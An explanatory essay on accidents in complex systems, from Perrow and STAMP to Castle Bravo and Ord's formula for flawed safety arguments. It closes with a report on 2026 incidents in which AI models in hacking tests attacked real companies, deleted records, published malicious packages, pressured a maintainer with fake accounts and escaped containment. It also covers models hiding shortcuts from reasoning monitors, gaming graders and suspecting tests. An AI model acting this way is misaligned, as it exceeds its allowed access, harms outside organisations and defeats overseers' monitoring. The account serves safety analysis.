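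The Berkeley researchers also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. Formally, an aircraft carrier is a steep hierarchy, and Rochlin and colleagues were surprised at how flexibly it worked from day to day. La Porte and Consolini described organisations that switch between ways of working. In quiet periods people follow rank and procedure. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill, and in an emergency everyone follows a rehearsed plan. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. If this works, an organisation can use both central and local control, at different times.

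Naval aviation did become much safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. The drop is partly due to a smaller fleet and better equipment, as well as better organisation. Learning to operate more safely took decades, and the Navy lost many aircraft in the meantime.

Perrow replies that air traffic control is safe because it has moved out of the dangerous part of his chart. Controllers now keep aircraft well apart and on narrow routes, so one mistake is less likely to lead to another. He thinks hazardous technologies usually develop this way, starting out complex and tightly coupled until people gradually make them more linear or loosen the coupling. He allows that nuclear power may develop the same way.

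*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson with Dulac and other colleagues, supports him on the facts. They point out that air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and limits what passes between them. The Berkeley group studied carrier operations in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. By an engineer's definition, neither system was tightly coupled.

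Another criticism of the Berkeley research, and a more important one for poorly understood technologies, is that the organisations it studied had unusual advantages. La Porte and Consolini wrote that the people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Their methods changed slowly, and safety was either the purpose of the work or easy to reconcile with it. Most dangerous technologies lack these advantages, because companies have to innovate and society seldom waits decades for full knowledge. The research is therefore good evidence that organisations can manage dangers they understand, but much weaker evidence that they can manage poorly understood ones.

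The researchers also picked organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether the habits they found there produced those records. Organisations with many accidents may have the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability*, which looks back on the original research, notes that the group studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, that may not represent the whole.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

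The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear weapons. These looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory because, although complex and dangerous, they had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan went through records of accidents and near misses to see which theory better predicted what the organisations had done.

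During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and raised the alarm for sabotage. The alarm also sounded at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, so it triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots, who knew there would be no drills during the crisis, thought a war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

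A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile launched from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The danger came from two harmless events coinciding, as Perrow's theory would predict.

Sagan also found safeguards that created new dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the radar station, commanders might have lost contact with both and concluded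 that the Soviets had attacked.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, and added two explanations that Perrow welcomed. The first was that people in large organisations have limited time and attention, so the solution they apply to a problem is often almost a matter of chance. The second was that groups within these organisations protect their own interests. As a result, training was ineffective, people often learned nothing from accidents, and production and macho values took priority over safety. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident.

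Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can take Sagan's accounts of near misses as proof of luck or as proof that the defences worked, since something stopped the accident each time. The absence of accidental nuclear explosions does not settle the question, because even if the chance of one had been 1 per cent a year, the odds of getting through 60 years without any would still have been better than even. Sagan's findings about learning are more useful, because the two views make different predictions about whether organisations learn. A highly reliable organisation ought to study its near misses and correct the causes, and he found that this often did not happen.

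### Whether anyone could prove the theory wrong

Perrow's claim that normal accidents are inevitable but rare is hard to test, because an accident in a complex, tightly coupled system supports it but a long period without one does not count against it. After decades of safety, a defender can conclude that the system was less complex or less tightly coupled than it seemed. Perrow's answer about air traffic control is plausible because the changes were real and anyone can check them, but the same argument would protect the theory against almost any counterexample.

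Perrow acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He might, he wrote, have inferred some systems' positions on the chart from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" and said that a proper test would need other systems and more rigorous concepts.

Leveson and colleagues argue that the chart also fails as a prediction. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the worst quadrant but have excellent safety records, while mining is low on the chart and has always been dangerous. They object to giving a whole industry one position on the chart, since engineers can build reactors or spacecraft with very different amounts of coupling. They suggest that Perrow may have generalised from American nuclear power, where most plants followed one basic design.

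At least one of these objections fails. Leveson and colleagues cite the many accidents at oil refineries and chemical plants against Perrow, because they count these plants as manufacturing, which he rated as safe. But his chart lists chemical plants separately, among the most dangerous systems. Overall accident rates are also a poor test of a theory that covers only one rare type of accident. A better test would measure the two properties at each plant before looking at its accidents. Perrow reports that Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker did something like this for the petroleum industry and that the results supported his theory. Their work shows that the theory is testable, but one industry is a narrow basis for a claim about technology in general.

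### Leveson's alternative

Leveson and colleagues think Perrow and the Berkeley group both misunderstand what an accident is. Both mostly assume that accidents start when something fails, so they argue about whether back-ups can make up for the failure. But a system can kill people even when every part meets its specification. Reliability and safety are different properties, and improving one can harm the other. Leveson and colleagues note that, according to calculations, reactors of the Chernobyl type would run for 10,000 years between failures.

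Their main example is the *Mars Polar Lander*, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they jolted the sensors meant to detect the ground. Engineers expected this and did not consider it a fault. The software treated the resulting signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, sensors, software and engines all worked as specified, but the designers had failed to consider how they would work together.

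Leveson's method, called STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first write down the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then work out who or what enforces each condition, from a valve or a computer program up to managers, regulators and legislators. Orders and rules pass down this hierarchy, and information about what is happening must come back up. An accident means control was inadequate somewhere, whether or not a part broke.

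Each controller, human or automatic, also relies on a model of the thing it controls, and many accidents happen when the model and reality differ. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed that the relief valve was closed and the reactor had too much water, and their actions were sensible given that belief. The feedback was at fault, since the light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position, and no gauge measured the water around the core. The same analysis applies to Babcock & Wilcox, which learned of the Davis-Besse incident but issued no new instruction.

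Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that back-ups have limits, but they say back-ups are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the design, loosen the coupling between its parts or add interlocks that block dangerous actions. Giving more authority to the people on the spot helps only in some cases. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can safely call off a landing because the aircraft can circle over empty sea and try again. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway, and only someone who can see the whole airport can prevent that.

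Leveson's group has used STAMP on real projects, including NASA's plans to return to the Moon. In their simulation, pushing people to work faster shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because it created extra rework, and made the design much less safe. This surprised the managers. STAMP can therefore produce specific advice, but a simulation does not show that organisations using it have fewer accidents.

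STAMP also shares a weakness with Perrow's theory. Its general claim is hard to refute, because almost any accident can count as a failure of control once investigators know what happened. Its value lies in helping engineers find hazards before an accident, and that depends on what they know. At Babcock & Wilcox, Dunn could state the condition that operators had to maintain, and the company only had to pass it on. Engineers can't write a rule like that for a hazard nobody knows about. Leveson and colleagues accept that most high-risk systems have to operate without complete technical knowledge, and they want designers to treat that uncertainty as part of the risk.

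## The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, codenamed Bravo, was the first in a series called Castle. The bomb's designers at the Los Alamos laboratory expected it to release about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. The explosion released 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and remains the largest American nuclear explosion. Radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat.

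In the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island accidents, someone who worked for the reactor's makers understood the danger, but the operators did not. Los Alamos scientists helped run the Bikini test themselves, and nobody could have corrected their estimate of the bomb's power because nobody knew more about such bombs.

### The lithium explanation

Published figures for the predicted yield vary. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives 4 to 8. The actual yield was about two to four times the prediction, depending on which figure is used.

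A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat a second fuel until its atoms fuse. In Bravo, this fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits an atom of lithium-6, the lighter kind of lithium, the atom splits into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Egon Bretscher found at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 that deuterium was a hundred times more likely to react with tritium than with other deuterium. A bomb's yield therefore depends heavily on how much tritium it makes.

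Only 40 per cent of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, and according to the usual account, the designers assumed that it would add nothing to the yield. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6.

Physicists knew very little about lithium-7 at the time. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, point out that a Los Alamos physicist published an estimate of its tritium production on the day of the test. The estimate covered only one of the possible reactions and was about a seventh of the modern value. By July a colleague had calculated a figure within 8 per cent of today's.

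Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, nevertheless call the lithium explanation false. In Los Alamos simulations of Bravo using modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the rival weapons laboratory, got similar results with different codes. The published paper gives the conclusion without the calculations, so outsiders cannot check it, but agreement between two laboratories is strong evidence. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

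The experts were therefore wrong about their device, and for decades many of them probably misunderstood their error. The lithium explanation appears in internal Los Alamos documents as well as in popular histories. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about legal challenges to particle colliders, also uses it to explain why Romeo, a later test in the series, produced 11 megatons, three times the prediction. Bates and Chadwick discuss only Bravo, so they don't explain Romeo's yield.

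### The islanders and the *Lucky Dragon*

Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away, within five hours. About 665 people in the Marshall Islands received too much radiation, according to *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). Nobody had told the Marshallese what to do about fallout. Jabwe, Rongelap's health practitioner, guessed that the powder was fallout, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water.

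Officials estimated at the time that the 64 people on Rongelap Island had received about 130 roentgens, a unit of radiation exposure. The limit for the Americans running the test was 3.9 roentgens. Over the following weeks, islanders developed skin burns, hair loss and changes in their blood. Many who had been exposed as children later developed thyroid disease. The Rongelap people went home in 1957, when the island was still contaminated, although doctors had recommended that they avoid all further radiation for at least 12 years.

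The *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a tuna boat with a crew of 23, was about 85 miles from the explosion and 25 miles outside the zone the United States had closed. The zone was meant mainly to keep foreign observers away, and it did not mark where fallout might land. American radar searches before the test missed the boat. The crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Kunkle and Ristvet report that American doctors attributed his death more to his treatment, which included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma, than to the radiation. Those doctors worked for the government that had exploded the bomb, and Kuboyama would not have needed treatment without the fallout.

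In May 1954 Marshall Islanders petitioned for an end to nuclear tests in the area, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. Los Alamos says the public outcry over Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

### Yield, wind and evacuation

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even if the bomb had produced only its expected yield. Their best evidence is Union, a later test in the same series that yielded 7 megatons. Its cloud rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, not much different from Bravo's.

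The scientists had also considered yields as high as fifteen megatons. Less than two weeks before the test, the designers sent the task force an upper limit for safety planning. They did not expect the bomb to reach that limit, and the actual yield fell within it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told planners to use an even higher figure when setting distances for aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

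The more harmful mistake was in the fallout forecast. In 1952 the wind had carried fallout from a 10-megaton test called Mike over open sea, where nobody was set up to measure it properly. Scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris, and many thought the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above about 60,000 feet.

For Bravo, planners therefore assumed that dangerous debris would fall from a column 15 miles wide below the stratosphere. They added safety margins by counting 12 hours of fallout instead of six and including smaller particles than before. These margins did not help because the planners were wrong about where the debris would fall from. Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across in the stratosphere, and coarse particles of pulverised coral quickly fell out of it.

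In July 1953, Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, had already reported that fallout might have come from the cloud's upper part. Planners calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to land and by then would no longer be dangerous. This looks more like an honest mistake than like the ignored warnings at Chernobyl, because Plank had reported only a possibility and the planners had a reason to discount it.

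The wind's role is harder to judge. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said afterwards that the wind had shifted unexpectedly, but the task force's records show that the important high-altitude winds were only about 10 degrees off the forecast. At the midnight briefing, officers had considered that low-level winds might blow towards Rongelap, but judged them too slow to carry fallout that far. An Air Force reconstruction put most of the radioactivity in the stem of the cloud, which would make the lower winds more important. Kunkle and Ristvet prefer a Navy reconstruction that puts most of the radioactivity in the top of the cloud, because it better matches the particles found on the islands and the fallout that scientists measured at sea after another Castle test.

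Decisions about evacuation mattered more. Before Mike, the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. For Castle, planners avoided evacuations because of the apparent lack of fallout from Mike and a tight budget. About eight hours after Bravo exploded, a radiation monitor went off its scale at the American weather station on Rongerik, an atoll near Rongelap. An aircraft then reported clean air, but it was not where commanders thought it was. That evening they ordered more survey flights, but the orders sat in the command ship's radio room for about 12 hours. Ships and aircraft did not evacuate Rongelap until the morning of 3 March, two days after the test.

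The task force never evacuated Ailuk, an atoll with about 400 people, although two ships were available. Officials expected a dose there of 13 roentgens, more than three times the limit for their own personnel. Commanders already had the measurements when they made that decision, so it did not result from any surprise in the physics. They judged that a dose of that size would cause no medical problems, and Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that they may also have feared deaths during an evacuation.

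### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, during work on the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen atoms to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon concluded that this could not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosions.

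They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, because a reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses at such temperatures, so they deliberately assumed that it fuses very easily. Even then, the losses were always larger. The margin was smallest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a far bigger bomb than any then planned, and the gas also loses energy in another way, which widened the margin further.

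The 1946 Los Alamos report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nitrogen fusion reaction to spread through the air, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The conclusion was correct. Hundreds of atmospheric tests followed, including a Soviet one of about 50 megatons in 1961, and none ignited the air.

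### What two calculations can show

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the ignition calculation and the Bravo prediction as evidence of how far to trust experts working with new physics. The experts got the first right and the second wrong. Ord thinks this record was not reliable enough to risk humanity's future on, though he does not conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50 per cent.

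Two examples are very weak evidence of how often such calculations fail. Even in a random sample, one failure in two would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. This sample is also far from random. Bravo is famous because the prediction failed, whereas if the ignition calculation had been wrong in the dangerous direction, there might have been nobody left to record the failure.

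The tasks were also different. The Bravo designers needed a best estimate of the yield, which would be wrong if it was too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that one quantity was smaller than another, and where they were uncertain they could choose assumptions that overstated the danger. The upper limit on Bravo's yield was the same kind of calculation, and the actual yield stayed below it. Counting that limit would make the record two right and one wrong, and adding the fallout forecast would make it two of each. The fallout forecast is the more worrying example for anyone relying on safety margins, because it was wrong even though the forecasters had tried to be cautious too.

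The pair does support a more modest claim. Highly capable scientists who know the stakes are high can still make a large error, so nobody should treat the chance of one as negligible. This holds whether or not lithium-7 was the cause.

### A formula for flawed safety arguments

Ord, writing with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, had already turned this concern into a formula. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, their figure assumes that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

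P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and it is the only one of these numbers that a safety report normally gives. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the risk of disaster is one in a thousand:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

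The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. Even if a report concludes that a disaster is impossible, some risk remains because the report could be wrong. The correction matters only for very small probabilities, and an estimate of 10 per cent would hardly change.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist at a conference who put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole at less than one in 10^40. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure is almost useless for judging the actual risk.

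The main difficulty is estimating the other two numbers. To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues look at error rates in other fields. One statistical study suggested that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Given these figures, one in a thousand is not absurdly pessimistic, but error rates in medicine are a poor guide to those in a physics calculation that many people have checked because the world might depend on it.

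A closer comparison is the safety case for an earlier American collider, which relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers pointed out that Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, so the flaw in the argument did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

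That makes the risk given a flawed argument even harder to estimate, because it requires a guess about what the experts have overlooked. The total depends heavily on that guess. With the other figures from the example unchanged, it varies as follows:

| Risk of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

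A critic could say that the formula therefore lets people reach whatever answer they like, or that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it. This reply is less helpful when someone has proposed a specific way a new technology could cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough numbers on the grounds that risk managers often have nothing better and doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make the estimate, but not to trust the exact result much.

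Whatever the exact numbers, Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, setting one team to look for dangers that another has missed, and finding separate arguments for the same conclusion. Physicists took the last approach in the later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so be stopped inside stars and planets, and that if both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars still ruled out a black hole that could quickly consume the Earth.

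## AI models that reached real systems during tests in 2026

Several times in 2026, frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, broke into the computers of real organisations while developers were testing the models' hacking ability. None of the break-ins was catastrophic, but the developers were wrong about what their test machines were connected to and about what a model would do once it got out of the test environment.

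The first case became public on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own records. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the first explanation.

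### A test environment with an open connection

All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, a standard way to measure hacking ability. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. To measure the models' full ability, Anthropic ran them without the filters that normally block hacking, which is safe only if the exercises are cut off from real systems.

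The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the open internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says neither knew about the connection until the July review. The instructions also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

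Testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the runs could have revealed the mistake. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

The review covered about 141,000 test runs, but Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant ones, and the agent missed some. The fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August, when staff were collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, including many unrelated to hacking, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

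### The four break-ins

In July, Anthropic considered the Claude Opus 4.7 case the most damaging. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real company's web address. In four separate runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it. It took login details, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and also deleted records.

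Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was intended for the fictional company's computers to install. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages on isolated machines to check them. One of the 15 systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company that owned it.

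The third case involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine switched off after 24 hours, as configured, and the model searched for it. The model mistook some unrelated companies' systems for other contestants' targets, broke into them, downloaded files and left a program for controlling a machine remotely. It stopped when it identified the name of a real company.

The fourth model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely but does not think it was worse than the others.

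### The evidence the models discounted

These models write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators can read how each one explained its situation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if it was on the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. A model's training data ends some time before its release, so the current date can look like a future one. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

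Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the systems were real. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its steps. For the research model, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent, although these cover only the part of the run when it was actively investigating the question.

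Anthropic also edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5 and restarted it from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which the model kept acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, it should have stopped more often when it changed its mind about them. Telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the upload every time, though in 22 per cent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

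Mythos 5 also seems to have kept going partly because it was already under way. Anthropic replayed the runs and, near the points where the model had done harm, inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more steps since.

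In July Anthropic had credited the research model with stopping by itself, but the replays make that look more like luck. In replays that began when the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model give up without a penalty if the test environment had broken, the model quit in every replay within four steps of losing its target. Being given a task that it could neither finish nor leave was probably part of the problem, which is consistent with the January incident.

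Whereas the people in the control rooms at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island misunderstood the machine, in 2026 the makers misunderstood the test, and the system they were testing also acted on a mistaken view of its surroundings. The Patriot's computer also misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile, but it was only applying fixed criteria to radar data. Claude collected evidence about where it was, reasoned about it in writing, reached the wrong conclusion and kept going. Each of these runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

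Opus 4.7 is a partial exception. It worked out that the company was real. Its mistake was assuming that a real company could be part of the exercise, an assumption it hardly ever checked.

### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept pursuing the task even when that could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. It had seen milder forms of both in earlier models. The company admitted that it had been too confident in July about what the models believed, because its only evidence was the models' own statements.

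Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its first verdict was more favourable than the revised one. The revision is more credible because it goes against the company's interest and rests on experiments. But AI models graded most of the results, as there were too many for staff to check by hand. The evidence about what Mythos 5 "really" believed is also thin. The model was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not see (27 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent otherwise). Readings of its internal activity sometimes suggested doubts that it had not written down, but Anthropic calls those readings inconclusive. The company has given METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation.

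Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. It also maintains that a properly isolated test would have prevented all four incidents. That is compatible with the new verdict, because the models got out through the open connection and their misalignment helps explain what they did next.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, so the models were operating outside the conditions they were designed for without anyone noticing. Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not identify a single cause.

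Anthropic has since added exercises of this kind to its tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing about 30 per cent of the time. When Anthropic checked its monitoring against the original incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. The monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they took the model's reasoning as evidence that nothing was real.

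### Similar cases elsewhere

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. In August, CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access it had granted deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*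 (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

The model reasoned in this test much as it had in Anthropic's case, even though nobody had wrongly believed this test was offline. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree, so the problem does not seem to come from one company's training.

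UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that most testing could resume, with monitoring during tests and tighter control of internet access.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had a second model escape two months after it disclosed the first. It had already paused some training in August, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure its research systems and monitor its models' reasoning more widely. On 20 September, a research model in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot service. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the company's kill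 switch failed.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades the company had made after the Hugging Face incident, an earlier escape, had not been enough. A model had found a different gap in its defences.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier models now train without any live internet connection and that OpenAI's strongest models now continually probe the containment for weaknesses. According to the paper, a central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

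These measures limit the damage a model can do even if nobody has predicted its behaviour. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which do depend on prediction. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes them as a goal and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

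### A penalty in the wrong place

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all rely partly on reading what models write while they reason. An error at Google showed how training can unintentionally make that evidence less reliable.

Much of a model's training consists of giving it tasks and rewarding good results. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the job properly, such as passing an automatic check without solving the underlying problem. Developers can penalise shortcuts when they find them. But if the penalty depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid it either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

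Google's policy is therefore not to penalise the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Judged by its reasoning alone, the model would have seemed to be becoming much more honest in its work, but part of the change was that it had become less open about its shortcuts.

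Google's engineers had the policy because they understood this danger in general. A mistake in carrying it out led their own training run to break it without their knowledge.

Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Such results are reassuring only if models behave roughly the same way in tests as they do elsewhere.

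### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is lower because it counts only cases where investigators look inside the model and find signs that it is treating the situation as a test and that this affects a concrete choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of the test records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credits the company with publishing these numbers but objects that it gives almost no estimate of how suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

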